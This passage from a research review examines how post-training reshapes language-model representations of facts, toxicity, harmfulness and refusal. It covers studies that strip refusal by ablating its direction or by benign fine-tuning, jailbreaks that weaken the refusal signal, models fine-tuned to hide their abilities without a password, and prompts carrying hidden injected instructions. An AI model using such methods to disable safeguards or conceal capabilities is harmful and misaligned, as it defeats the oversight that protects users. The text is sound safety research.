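If the answer moves towards TRUE, the recorded representation carried information about the fact in a form that the model in the second run could use. When both runs use the same model, repeating the third step for every layer and position shows where information about the fact affects the answer. When the runs use different models, the experiment tests whether one model can use the other's representations.

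Du and colleagues first made these maps for Llama 3.1 8B, its official instruct version and a version post-trained only with SFT. They used seven sets of statements about cities, Spanish words, the sizes of numbers and facts taken from the SFT data. The base model's maps correlated with those of the two post-trained models at 0.979 to 0.998. For Mistral 7B, the correlations were above 0.96 in 13 of 14 comparisons. In the other comparison, the SFT model did the task so badly that patching couldn't locate anything.

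Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. The two statements in most pairs differ only in their subject, such as a city or a number, so patching a position before the subject has no effect in any model. Du and colleagues also set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences. Comparing the base model with an unrelated model of the same depth would show how high the correlation gets without any shared training.

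Representations from the base model almost always worked when patched into the post-trained model, whereas representations patched in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones. The asymmetry makes sense because the post-trained model's layers started out as the base model's layers, while the base model's layers were never trained on the post-trained model's representations. Post-training may have changed only the form or scale in which the model represents old facts, so the failures don't show that it added new facts.

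### Truthfulness and confidence

Du and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. To find it, they subtracted a model's mean representation of false statements from its mean representation of true ones in five sets of statements, then tested the direction on a sixth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from the base, SFT and instruct models were very similar. Using the base model's direction to classify the instruct model's representations gave accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than using the instruct model's own direction.

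The base model's truthfulness direction could also change the instruct model's answers. Without intervention, the instruct model labelled "The city of Paris is in China" FALSE with a probability of 1.00. Adding either its own truthfulness direction or the base model's made it answer TRUE with a probability of 0.94. Across all six sets, the two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Mistral 7B gave similar results. This is good evidence that the base and instruct models share a usable direction for labelling simple statements, though it doesn't establish that they use it when they write freely.

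Post-training often changes how confident a model is, and Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" could explain this. These are units in the last layer that scale the scores of all tokens up or down, which changes the model's confidence but not which token ranks first. Of the ten strongest candidates in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after post-training, so the change in confidence must come largely from something else.

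### Refusal

Refusal transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested it on 100 new requests of each kind. Removing the direction should reduce refusals of harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". The table gives the share of requests that each post-trained model refused.

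| Post-trained model | Test | No intervention | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Remove, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Add, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
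| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | Remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | Add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited use afterwards. The results for Llama Instruct and Gemma support this, but the SFT-only Llama and Qwen are clear exceptions. Adding the base direction made the SFT-only Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing it from Qwen cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, almost as far as removing Qwen's own direction did.

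The base direction may also be a poor measure of how the base model refuses. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%. A difference between harmful and harmless requests may reflect something other than the decision to refuse. Because the base model seldom refuses, this method could miss its refusal mechanism even if the aligned model has the same one.

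*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) had earlier tested the reverse transfer, from chat model to base model. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of harmful requests on average, while the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. Adding a chat model's refusal direction to its base model increased refusals. In Qwen and Gemma, removing that direction from the base model eliminated most of its refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training in these two families strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

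This result and the conclusion that the refusal direction changes can both be true, even though Du and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Gemma models. Post-training may keep much of the computation that produces a refusal but change what triggers it. If adding the chat direction makes a base model refuse, the base model's later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal. If the base direction has little effect on the chat model, the chat model relies on a signal other than the base model's average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Du and colleagues accept the earlier finding and didn't repeat the test of the chat direction in the base model.

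LLaMA 1 7B, the oldest model that Kissane and colleagues tested, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and behaved differently from the others. Its refusals were blunter than those of its chat version, Vicuna, and removing a refusal direction hardly changed how often it refused. In Vicuna, removing the refusal direction found in the chat model prevented refusals, but removing the one found in the base model did not. In this family, chat training seems to have added something new or substantially changed the refusal mechanism.

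It is also unclear how much of a modern base model's refusal comes from ordinary web text. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge knowing little about the pretraining data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which may include conversations with earlier chatbots. They also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset compiled before ChatGPT existed. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant. But many of those refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't do the task. A base model can therefore learn to refuse without training on chatbot answers, though it may refuse for different reasons than an aligned model.

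### One dictionary for two models

The experiments above start with a concept chosen by a person. A crosscoder instead finds concepts automatically and sorts them into shared concepts and concepts that only one model has. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which breaks each representation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary.

A crosscoder reads the two models' representations of the same text at the same layer. For each feature *j*, it computes one activation, *f*ⱼ, which measures how strongly the feature is present. It then reconstructs both representations:

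base representation ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *b*ⱼ + constant

chat representation ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *c*ⱼ + constant

A crosscoder gives each feature one vector for the base model, *b*ⱼ, and another for the chat model, *c*ⱼ. Suppose a feature for French cities has an activation of 2, with *b* = (1, 0) and *c* = (1, 0.5). It then adds (2, 0) to the reconstruction of the base model's activations and (2, 1) to the reconstruction of the chat model's. If training the crosscoder shrinks *b* to zero, the feature adds nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and early work with crosscoders took such features to be new in the chat model.

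*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of these apparently new features were not new. The original training loss adds a penalty of *f*ⱼ × (length of *b*ⱼ + length of *c*ⱼ) to keep the number of active features small. This penalty can hide a shared concept in two ways.

A crosscoder's penalty on vector length can shrink a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's representation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and the loss is the squared error plus 1 for each unit of length. The loss is lowest at lengths of 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept then appears to be exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

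The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features. If a shared feature has an activation of 1 and two vectors of length 1, its penalty is 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always activate together each have a penalty of 1, so their total is also 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature, and the crosscoder's results can make it look as if one concept disappeared during post-training and another took its place.

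Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model. They then measured how well each feature's chat vector could explain the base model's representations, including the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the 3,176 features were also present in the base model.

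To correct this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, here about 100 per token. A split concept now takes up two of those places instead of one, which discourages splitting. There is also no length penalty to shrink a weak vector to zero. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

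### What was new in the chat model

The features that remained mostly concern how to handle a conversation. One activates on requests for harmful instructions and another on statements based on stereotypes. Others activate on questions about the model's own feelings, requests for a summary, or false claims by the user, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. The chat model refused to answer a question about making cheese when the researchers activated the feature for harmful instructions. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn.

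To measure how much these features matter, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model on 512 conversations but replaced its middle-layer representations with the base model's. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed its next-token predictions. Adding back all of the crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. They also ranked the 3,176 features that differed most between the models. Adding back the top half reduced the divergence near the start by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

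These figures don't cover the whole difference between base and chat behaviour. The later layers belonged to the chat model throughout, so the experiment measures only what had changed by the middle layer. The crosscoder also misses much of that change. Over whole answers, the part of the chat representations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct. And, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that the model learned in post-training from an old one that it now uses in new situations, so a refusal feature that appears new could already have existed in the base model.

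### Dictionaries of differences

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers questioned whether crosscoders were the right tool. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) points out that each feature takes up one place in the dictionary, but a shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models and an exclusive feature improves that of only one. Crosscoders therefore tend to learn shared features and miss small changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to correct this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. If nearly all of a crosscoder's features are shared, the method may be partly responsible.

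Dumas and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the chat model's representation minus the base model's. If the chat and base representations are (5, 3) and (5, 1), the autoencoder's input is (0, 2), so it uses none of its dictionary on what stayed the same. In the test described above, these difference dictionaries closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for crosscoders. A much smaller dictionary with 2,304 features still closed 82%, so a modest number of features can describe most of what chat training changed in this model's middle-layer representations. However, a difference dictionary contains no information about what the two models share, so it can't be used to list the concepts the chat model inherited.

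The same researchers also replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the chat model's, a few at a time. Early in this process, the hybrid model answered that OpenAI's ChatGPT had trained it. It correctly named Google only after they had replaced roughly the first 20 to 25 layers. They suggest that the chat layers represented "I am a chatbot" and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. This fits the suspicion that recent base models have learned some of their chatbot-like behaviour, perhaps including refusals, from text about chatbots.

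### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026) also used crosscoders, and found much larger feature turnover after SFT than after reinforcement learning. The researchers used each method to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same mathematics data. They then trained crosscoders on pairs of models, and one on the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models together. Most features were shared, so the difference in turnover came from features that seemed exclusive to one model.

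The researchers trained these crosscoders with the length penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and also used the lengths of a feature's vectors to judge whether it was exclusive to one model. Some of the SFT model's "exclusive" features are therefore probably base-model concepts that became stronger. Because the researchers used the same method for both kinds of training, the contrast may still show that SFT changed the representations more, but it is weaker evidence that SFT created new concepts.

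The paper also looked for features behind the reinforcement-learning model's gains outside mathematics. It selected questions that this model answered correctly and the base model didn't, then found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active after training across all five question sets. Amplifying them made the base models answer 12.5 to 56% of these questions correctly, which the paper takes as evidence that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. But the base models had originally answered all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance could only raise their scores. On a four-choice question, switching to a random other answer would be correct a third of the time. Several of the gains are no larger than that, so they are only weak evidence that the features helped the base models use knowledge they already had.

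### Toxic language after DPO

Few comparisons involve something that post-training was supposed to suppress. In the best-known one, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Each feedforward layer adds up 4,096 fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for the vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.

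They then used DPO to make the model less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every set of weights they compared, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic vectors became less active because many small changes in earlier layers added up to shift the representations away from the region that activates those vectors. For the prompt "Holy", for example, the original model's most likely next word was an expletive. After DPO, it was "cow", and the expletive ranked fourth.

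Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. To test this, they made seven of the toxic vectors much easier to activate, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before DPO. The vectors could therefore still produce toxic text after a small change to the weights. But this doesn't show that the change reversed what DPO had done, because the same change would probably make any version of the model more toxic.

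Later work confirmed that the vectors remain after DPO but revised the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic units to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by reducing these units' activations.

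Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small changes across all the feedforward units. After DPO, 52 to 58% of the units pushed the representation less far in the toxic direction, and most of the rest pushed it further, so the total push towards toxicity fell slightly. Yang and colleagues sorted the units that pushed less into four groups, by whether each unit's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative before DPO. Copying the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the original models reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma.

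The four groups may not be four separate mechanisms. Together they include every unit whose change reduced the push towards toxicity, so it isn't surprising that copying only those changes works well. But the experiment does show that the effect is spread across too many units for a few toxic ones to explain it. This is compatible with the earlier result that seven vectors can restore toxicity, because a few units can be enough to produce toxic text even if suppressing them isn't the main way DPO prevents it.

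Yang and colleagues infer that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. The surviving vectors support the claim about masking for toxic language, but the claim about small disruptions doesn't follow from the changes being spread across many units. If thousands of units each contribute a little, disrupting a few of them might have little effect. Testing this would require disrupting random sets of units and measuring how quickly toxicity returns.

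### From ordinary facts to harmful knowledge

These comparisons make it very likely that an aligned model inherits most of its concepts from the base model, since many base-model representations and directions still work in it. However, most of the inherited concepts that researchers tested were ones that post-training had no reason to suppress, such as the location of Paris. Their survival is only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge, which safety training is meant to suppress.

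The toxicity studies examined something that training did target, but swearing and insults are mostly a matter of word choice. A model can stop swearing and still retain every swear word, whereas correct instructions for a weapon require many specific facts in the right order. The new refusal features in Gemma's chat model respond to requests for such instructions, so they also don't show whether the knowledge needed to answer carries over.

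Researchers could test this more directly by adapting Du and colleagues' method. They would write true and false statements about a hazardous subject, check that the base model can tell them apart, and repeat the patching within and between the two models. If patches from the base model worked but patches from the aligned model's own run on the true statement didn't, the aligned model could still use the knowledge when it was patched in but no longer retrieved it without help. If both worked, the individual facts would have survived in usable form. Even then, recognising a true statement is much easier than writing a correct set of instructions, so researchers would also have to test what the model can produce.

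## How aligned models represent harmful requests and refusal

A model that starts complying with harmful requests may have stopped representing them as harmful, or it may still represent them as harmful but no longer refuse. Its answers look the same in either case, so researchers examine how the model represents a request before it starts to answer.

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that chat models' refusals depend on a single refusal direction in their activations.

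*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found several directions that influence refusal independently, as well as cones of directions that influence refusal. A cone contains every direction formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few basic directions. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1). The paper also showed that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can combine them so that changing one alters the effect of the other.

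Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as refusing hate speech, declining tasks the model can't do and asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

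The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are weaker evidence of a common refusal component than they seem. All but one of the 11 directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from one to the other two have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The shared starting point could produce most of the similarity. The directions' matching effects on behaviour are better evidence of a common mechanism.

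Refusal may also depend on only part of the information a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied this in OLMo 3 7B, whose refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model. For 42 matched pairs of requests, the study patched increasingly large parts of a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from one request to the other. Patching more of the subspace changed the model's moral judgements more, but changed its refusals no more than patching a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of what caused refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to depend on broader moral content, so the result may not apply to aligned models in general.

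### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Developers wrap each user message in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. A few template tokens usually come between the end of a request and the start of the answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the representations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request by both points.

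Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions. They collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, then checked whether the representations of these requests were closer to those of correctly refused or correctly accepted requests.

| Request | Closest group at the request's last token | Closest group at the template's last token |
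| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The representations tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's response at the end of the template.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1. This low similarity doesn't prove that the model has separate concepts of harmfulness and refusal, because the two directions come from different token positions, and a model could encode one concept differently at each.

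Changing the model's activations gave better evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusal alone couldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

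The cake example is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a word associated with refusal. The refusal direction could have left the model's judgement alone, or it could have pushed the model towards saying "No". The conference slides include a more informative example, in which the model answers "Certainly" when asked whether making a bomb could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction changes this answer to "No", whereas a signal for harmfulness should have reinforced "Certainly".

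In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name for something that makes refusal-like words more likely, and that it is unclear whether models have a higher-level concept of declining to answer. They also found that harmfulness directions varied more across types of harm than refusal directions did.

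The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal. For Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple their harmfulness and refusal directions more tightly, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability.

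### What post-training adds

If recognition and refusal are separate, post-training could have improved one without the other. Weng, He and colleagues tested this in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), using 18 pairs of base and instruct models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used a probe to measure how well the attention and feedforward updates each distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. They also measured how much each update raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and how much larger this effect was for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

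The probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve their performance. But the feedforward layers' contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs, while the attention layers' contribution rose in 12. The feedforward contribution also moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the feedforward updates' positive contribution before post-training and 64% afterwards.

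The lack of improvement in recognition is more informative than the increase in the feedforward contribution, because any model that learns to refuse has to raise the scores of refusal words somewhere. Weng and colleagues had measured the base and instruct models at different kinds of token, but the increase persisted when they gave six base-instruct pairs the same input and measured them at the same position.

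In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning. The feedforward contribution to refusal was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then jumped just before the answer began.

A probe for harmfulness in a base model may detect only vocabulary or style. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for seven kinds of harm through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. These directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even near the start of pretraining, when the network had learned almost nothing. Maruyama and Pace then tested them on harmless prompts made by replacing the dangerous content in harmful ones while keeping the sentence structure. On those prompts, the randomly initialised network performed near chance, and performance rose more steadily with training.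 A high probe score is therefore good evidence that the model recognises harm only if the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones.

The way developers train a model to refuse also affects how it computes refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ordinary SFT, SFT on written reasoning about safety decisions, and a form of preference training in three models. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three. A finding about refusal in one aligned model may therefore not hold for another that was trained differently.

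### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can make it refuse less, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to answer a question about robbing a bank, but answered it after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models that refuse less have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

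Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and obtained 138 new versions. The training datasets were Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (general or programming instructions), GSM8K (mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Most runs used LoRA, and 18 updated all the weights. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

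The experiment had four steps:

1. Collect 720 harmful and 720 harmless requests, and set aside 288 of each for testing.
2. In each original aligned model, train linear probes to separate the remaining requests, with one probe per layer at the request's last token and one at the template's last token.
3. Freeze the probes and apply them unchanged to every fine-tuned version of that model.
4. Compare how well they separate the test requests before and after fine-tuning.

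A frozen probe shows whether the information can still be read in the same way as before, whereas retraining a probe for each version would have shown only that the information was still present in some form.

Cao and colleagues measured separation by dividing the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores by the spread of scores within each group. They defined "retention" as the fraction of the original separation that remains after fine-tuning. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages start at 10 and 0 with a spread of 2, so the separation is 5. If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to 6 and increases the spread to 3, the separation falls to 2 and retention is 0.4.

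At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The representations at that token had moved in directions that preserved the probe's separation. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in versions where refusal had weakened and 0.87 in versions where it had held. Across all 138 versions, larger increases in compliance went with lower retention at the template's last token (rank correlation −0.87).

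The probe did worse at the template because harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. In versions with weakened refusal, the probe with its original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, but it never flagged a harmless one. It still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, so a new threshold could have separated them.

The drift was also largest for the harmful requests that models went on to answer. On a scale where 0 is the original harmless average and 1 is the original harmful average, these requests had a median of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those the models still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95.

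### Checking the probes

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and requests. The table gives median retention.

| Test | Request token, refusal weakened | Request token, refusal held | Template token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained for each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
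| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Requests matched for length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Similar safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for request length instead of harm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The retrained probes recovered part of the performance lost at the template token, so some of the information had only changed form, while the rest was no longer linearly decodable. The probe for request length also did worse there, so fine-tuning disrupts that position in general. But retention of harmfulness information correlated with refusal much more closely than retention of length information did.

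The claim that recognition survives depends most on the results for requests from datasets the probes had never seen. The main harmful requests came from different datasets than the harmless ones, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style, which harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to change much. On the unseen datasets, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and retention at the request token fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened. This is probably a fairer estimate than 1.03 of how much recognition survived, and it is still far above the 0.46 at the template token.

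The two positions differed less for the similar safe and unsafe prompts. Where refusal had weakened, retention at the template token was 0.80 for these prompts, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which prompts researchers use.

The correlation with compliance doesn't show that the change at the template token caused refusal to weaken. The model computes the first word of its answer at that token, so its representation there should differ depending on whether it is about to comply or refuse. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention did fall early, to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. But the models always chose their most likely next token, so an internal change could build up for some time before it altered an answer.

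Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. They stress that a model may not use the information a probe finds in its representations. Their results cover only supervised fine-tuning on English data. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern after training that taught models to accept harmful requests but changed their representations of harmfulness little.

### The shape of the activations

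Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of representations, whereas probes measure only separation along a direction. The method connects points that lie within a distance ε of each other, fills in the triangle between any three points that are all connected, and records how the pieces and holes change as ε grows.

Take four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1:

- When ε is below 1, no points are connected, so there are four separate pieces.
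- When ε reaches 1, the four sides appear. The points become a single piece, with a hole in the middle.
- When ε reaches √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear. The triangles fill in and the hole disappears.

Each feature has a bar that runs from the distance where it appears to the distance where it disappears. Bars for pieces are called 0-bars, and bars for loops around holes are 1-bars. The square has four 0-bars, three of which end at 1 while the fourth continues forever. It also has one 1-bar, which runs from 1 to 1.41. Four points on a line, each 1 apart from the next, have the same 0-bars but no 1-bar. Rotating the points doesn't change the bars, and doubling all the distances doubles the lengths of the bars.

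Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (*The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, 2026) used this method on six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point was a model's representation of the last token of a prompt. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts that included a document containing hidden instructions. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned two models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and compared the representations with and without the password.

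Adversarial inputs generally produced fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the 0-bars ended later on average, which means the points were more spread out. The number of loops had no consistent trend in Llama 3 70B, and one of the measures reversed at the last layer in each of two other models.

A classifier that used statistics from the bars distinguished ordinary from adversarial inputs perfectly. But it classified groups of 4,096 prompts at a time, and a slight difference between two kinds of prompt is much easier to detect in a large group than in a single prompt. Fay and colleagues also drew 64 groups of each kind, or more than 262,000 representations per kind, from a dataset of about 62,000 prompts, so the same prompts must have appeared in both training and test groups.

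The hidden instructions also came from several benchmarks, so part of the extra spread could reflect more varied text. A separate measure of local spread was more closely connected to refusal. In the middle layers, variation around hidden instructions that the model followed or ignored covered more directions than variation around ordinary prompts. Refused instructions occupied a more compressed region.

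These experiments compare different inputs to an already aligned model, or two modes of the same fine-tuned model. They don't compare a base model with its aligned version, so they don't show how alignment affected the topology and can't support Lian and colleagues' claim that harmful and harmless knowledge remain connected after alignment.

### Recognising harm and knowing how to cause it

The probe results make it likely that a model can still recognise many harmful requests while refusing fewer of them. They don't show that it knows how to carry those requests out, because every probe in these experiments took its reading before the model began to answer. A model could learn from news reports and safety warnings that nerve agents are dangerous without ever seeing a recipe for one.

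Rising compliance isn't evidence of such knowledge either, because Cao and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens and counted any substantive attempt to fulfil a request, even an incomplete one, as compliance. Confident but useless instructions would have counted the same as correct ones.

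## Locating harmful generation and safety in the weights

Probes can show that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but they don't identify the parts of the model that produce a harmful answer. A more direct test is to delete some of the weights and run the model again. If harmful answers disappear while other abilities survive, those weights were necessary for the harmful answers but not for the other abilities.

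*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to trace safe behaviour to under 3% of a model's weights. It also found that freezing those weights during later fine-tuning wasn't enough to keep the model safe. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to look for the weights that generate harmful content.

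### Choosing which weights to delete

Orgad and colleagues gave every weight *W* a score:

score = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Here *L* is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. To a first approximation, setting *W* to zero changes *L* by minus the score. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to producing harmful answers.

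Some of these weights also matter for ordinary language. To protect them, Orgad and colleagues computed a second score on harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and spared any weight that ranked near the top. For the harmful examples, they used answers that a copy of the same model, with its refusals disabled, wrote to 412 requests. The harmless examples were 412 instructions from Alpaca. The weights left to delete made up about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 of the eight billion in Llama 3.1 8B.

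### What the deletion changed

Orgad and colleagues made the models continue from a compliant opening to test what they could produce, not just what they would refuse. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how much specific, relevant information it gave. Deleting the weights cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.55 to 0.04. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. The score of Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct fell from 0.17 to almost zero, with similar losses in general ability.

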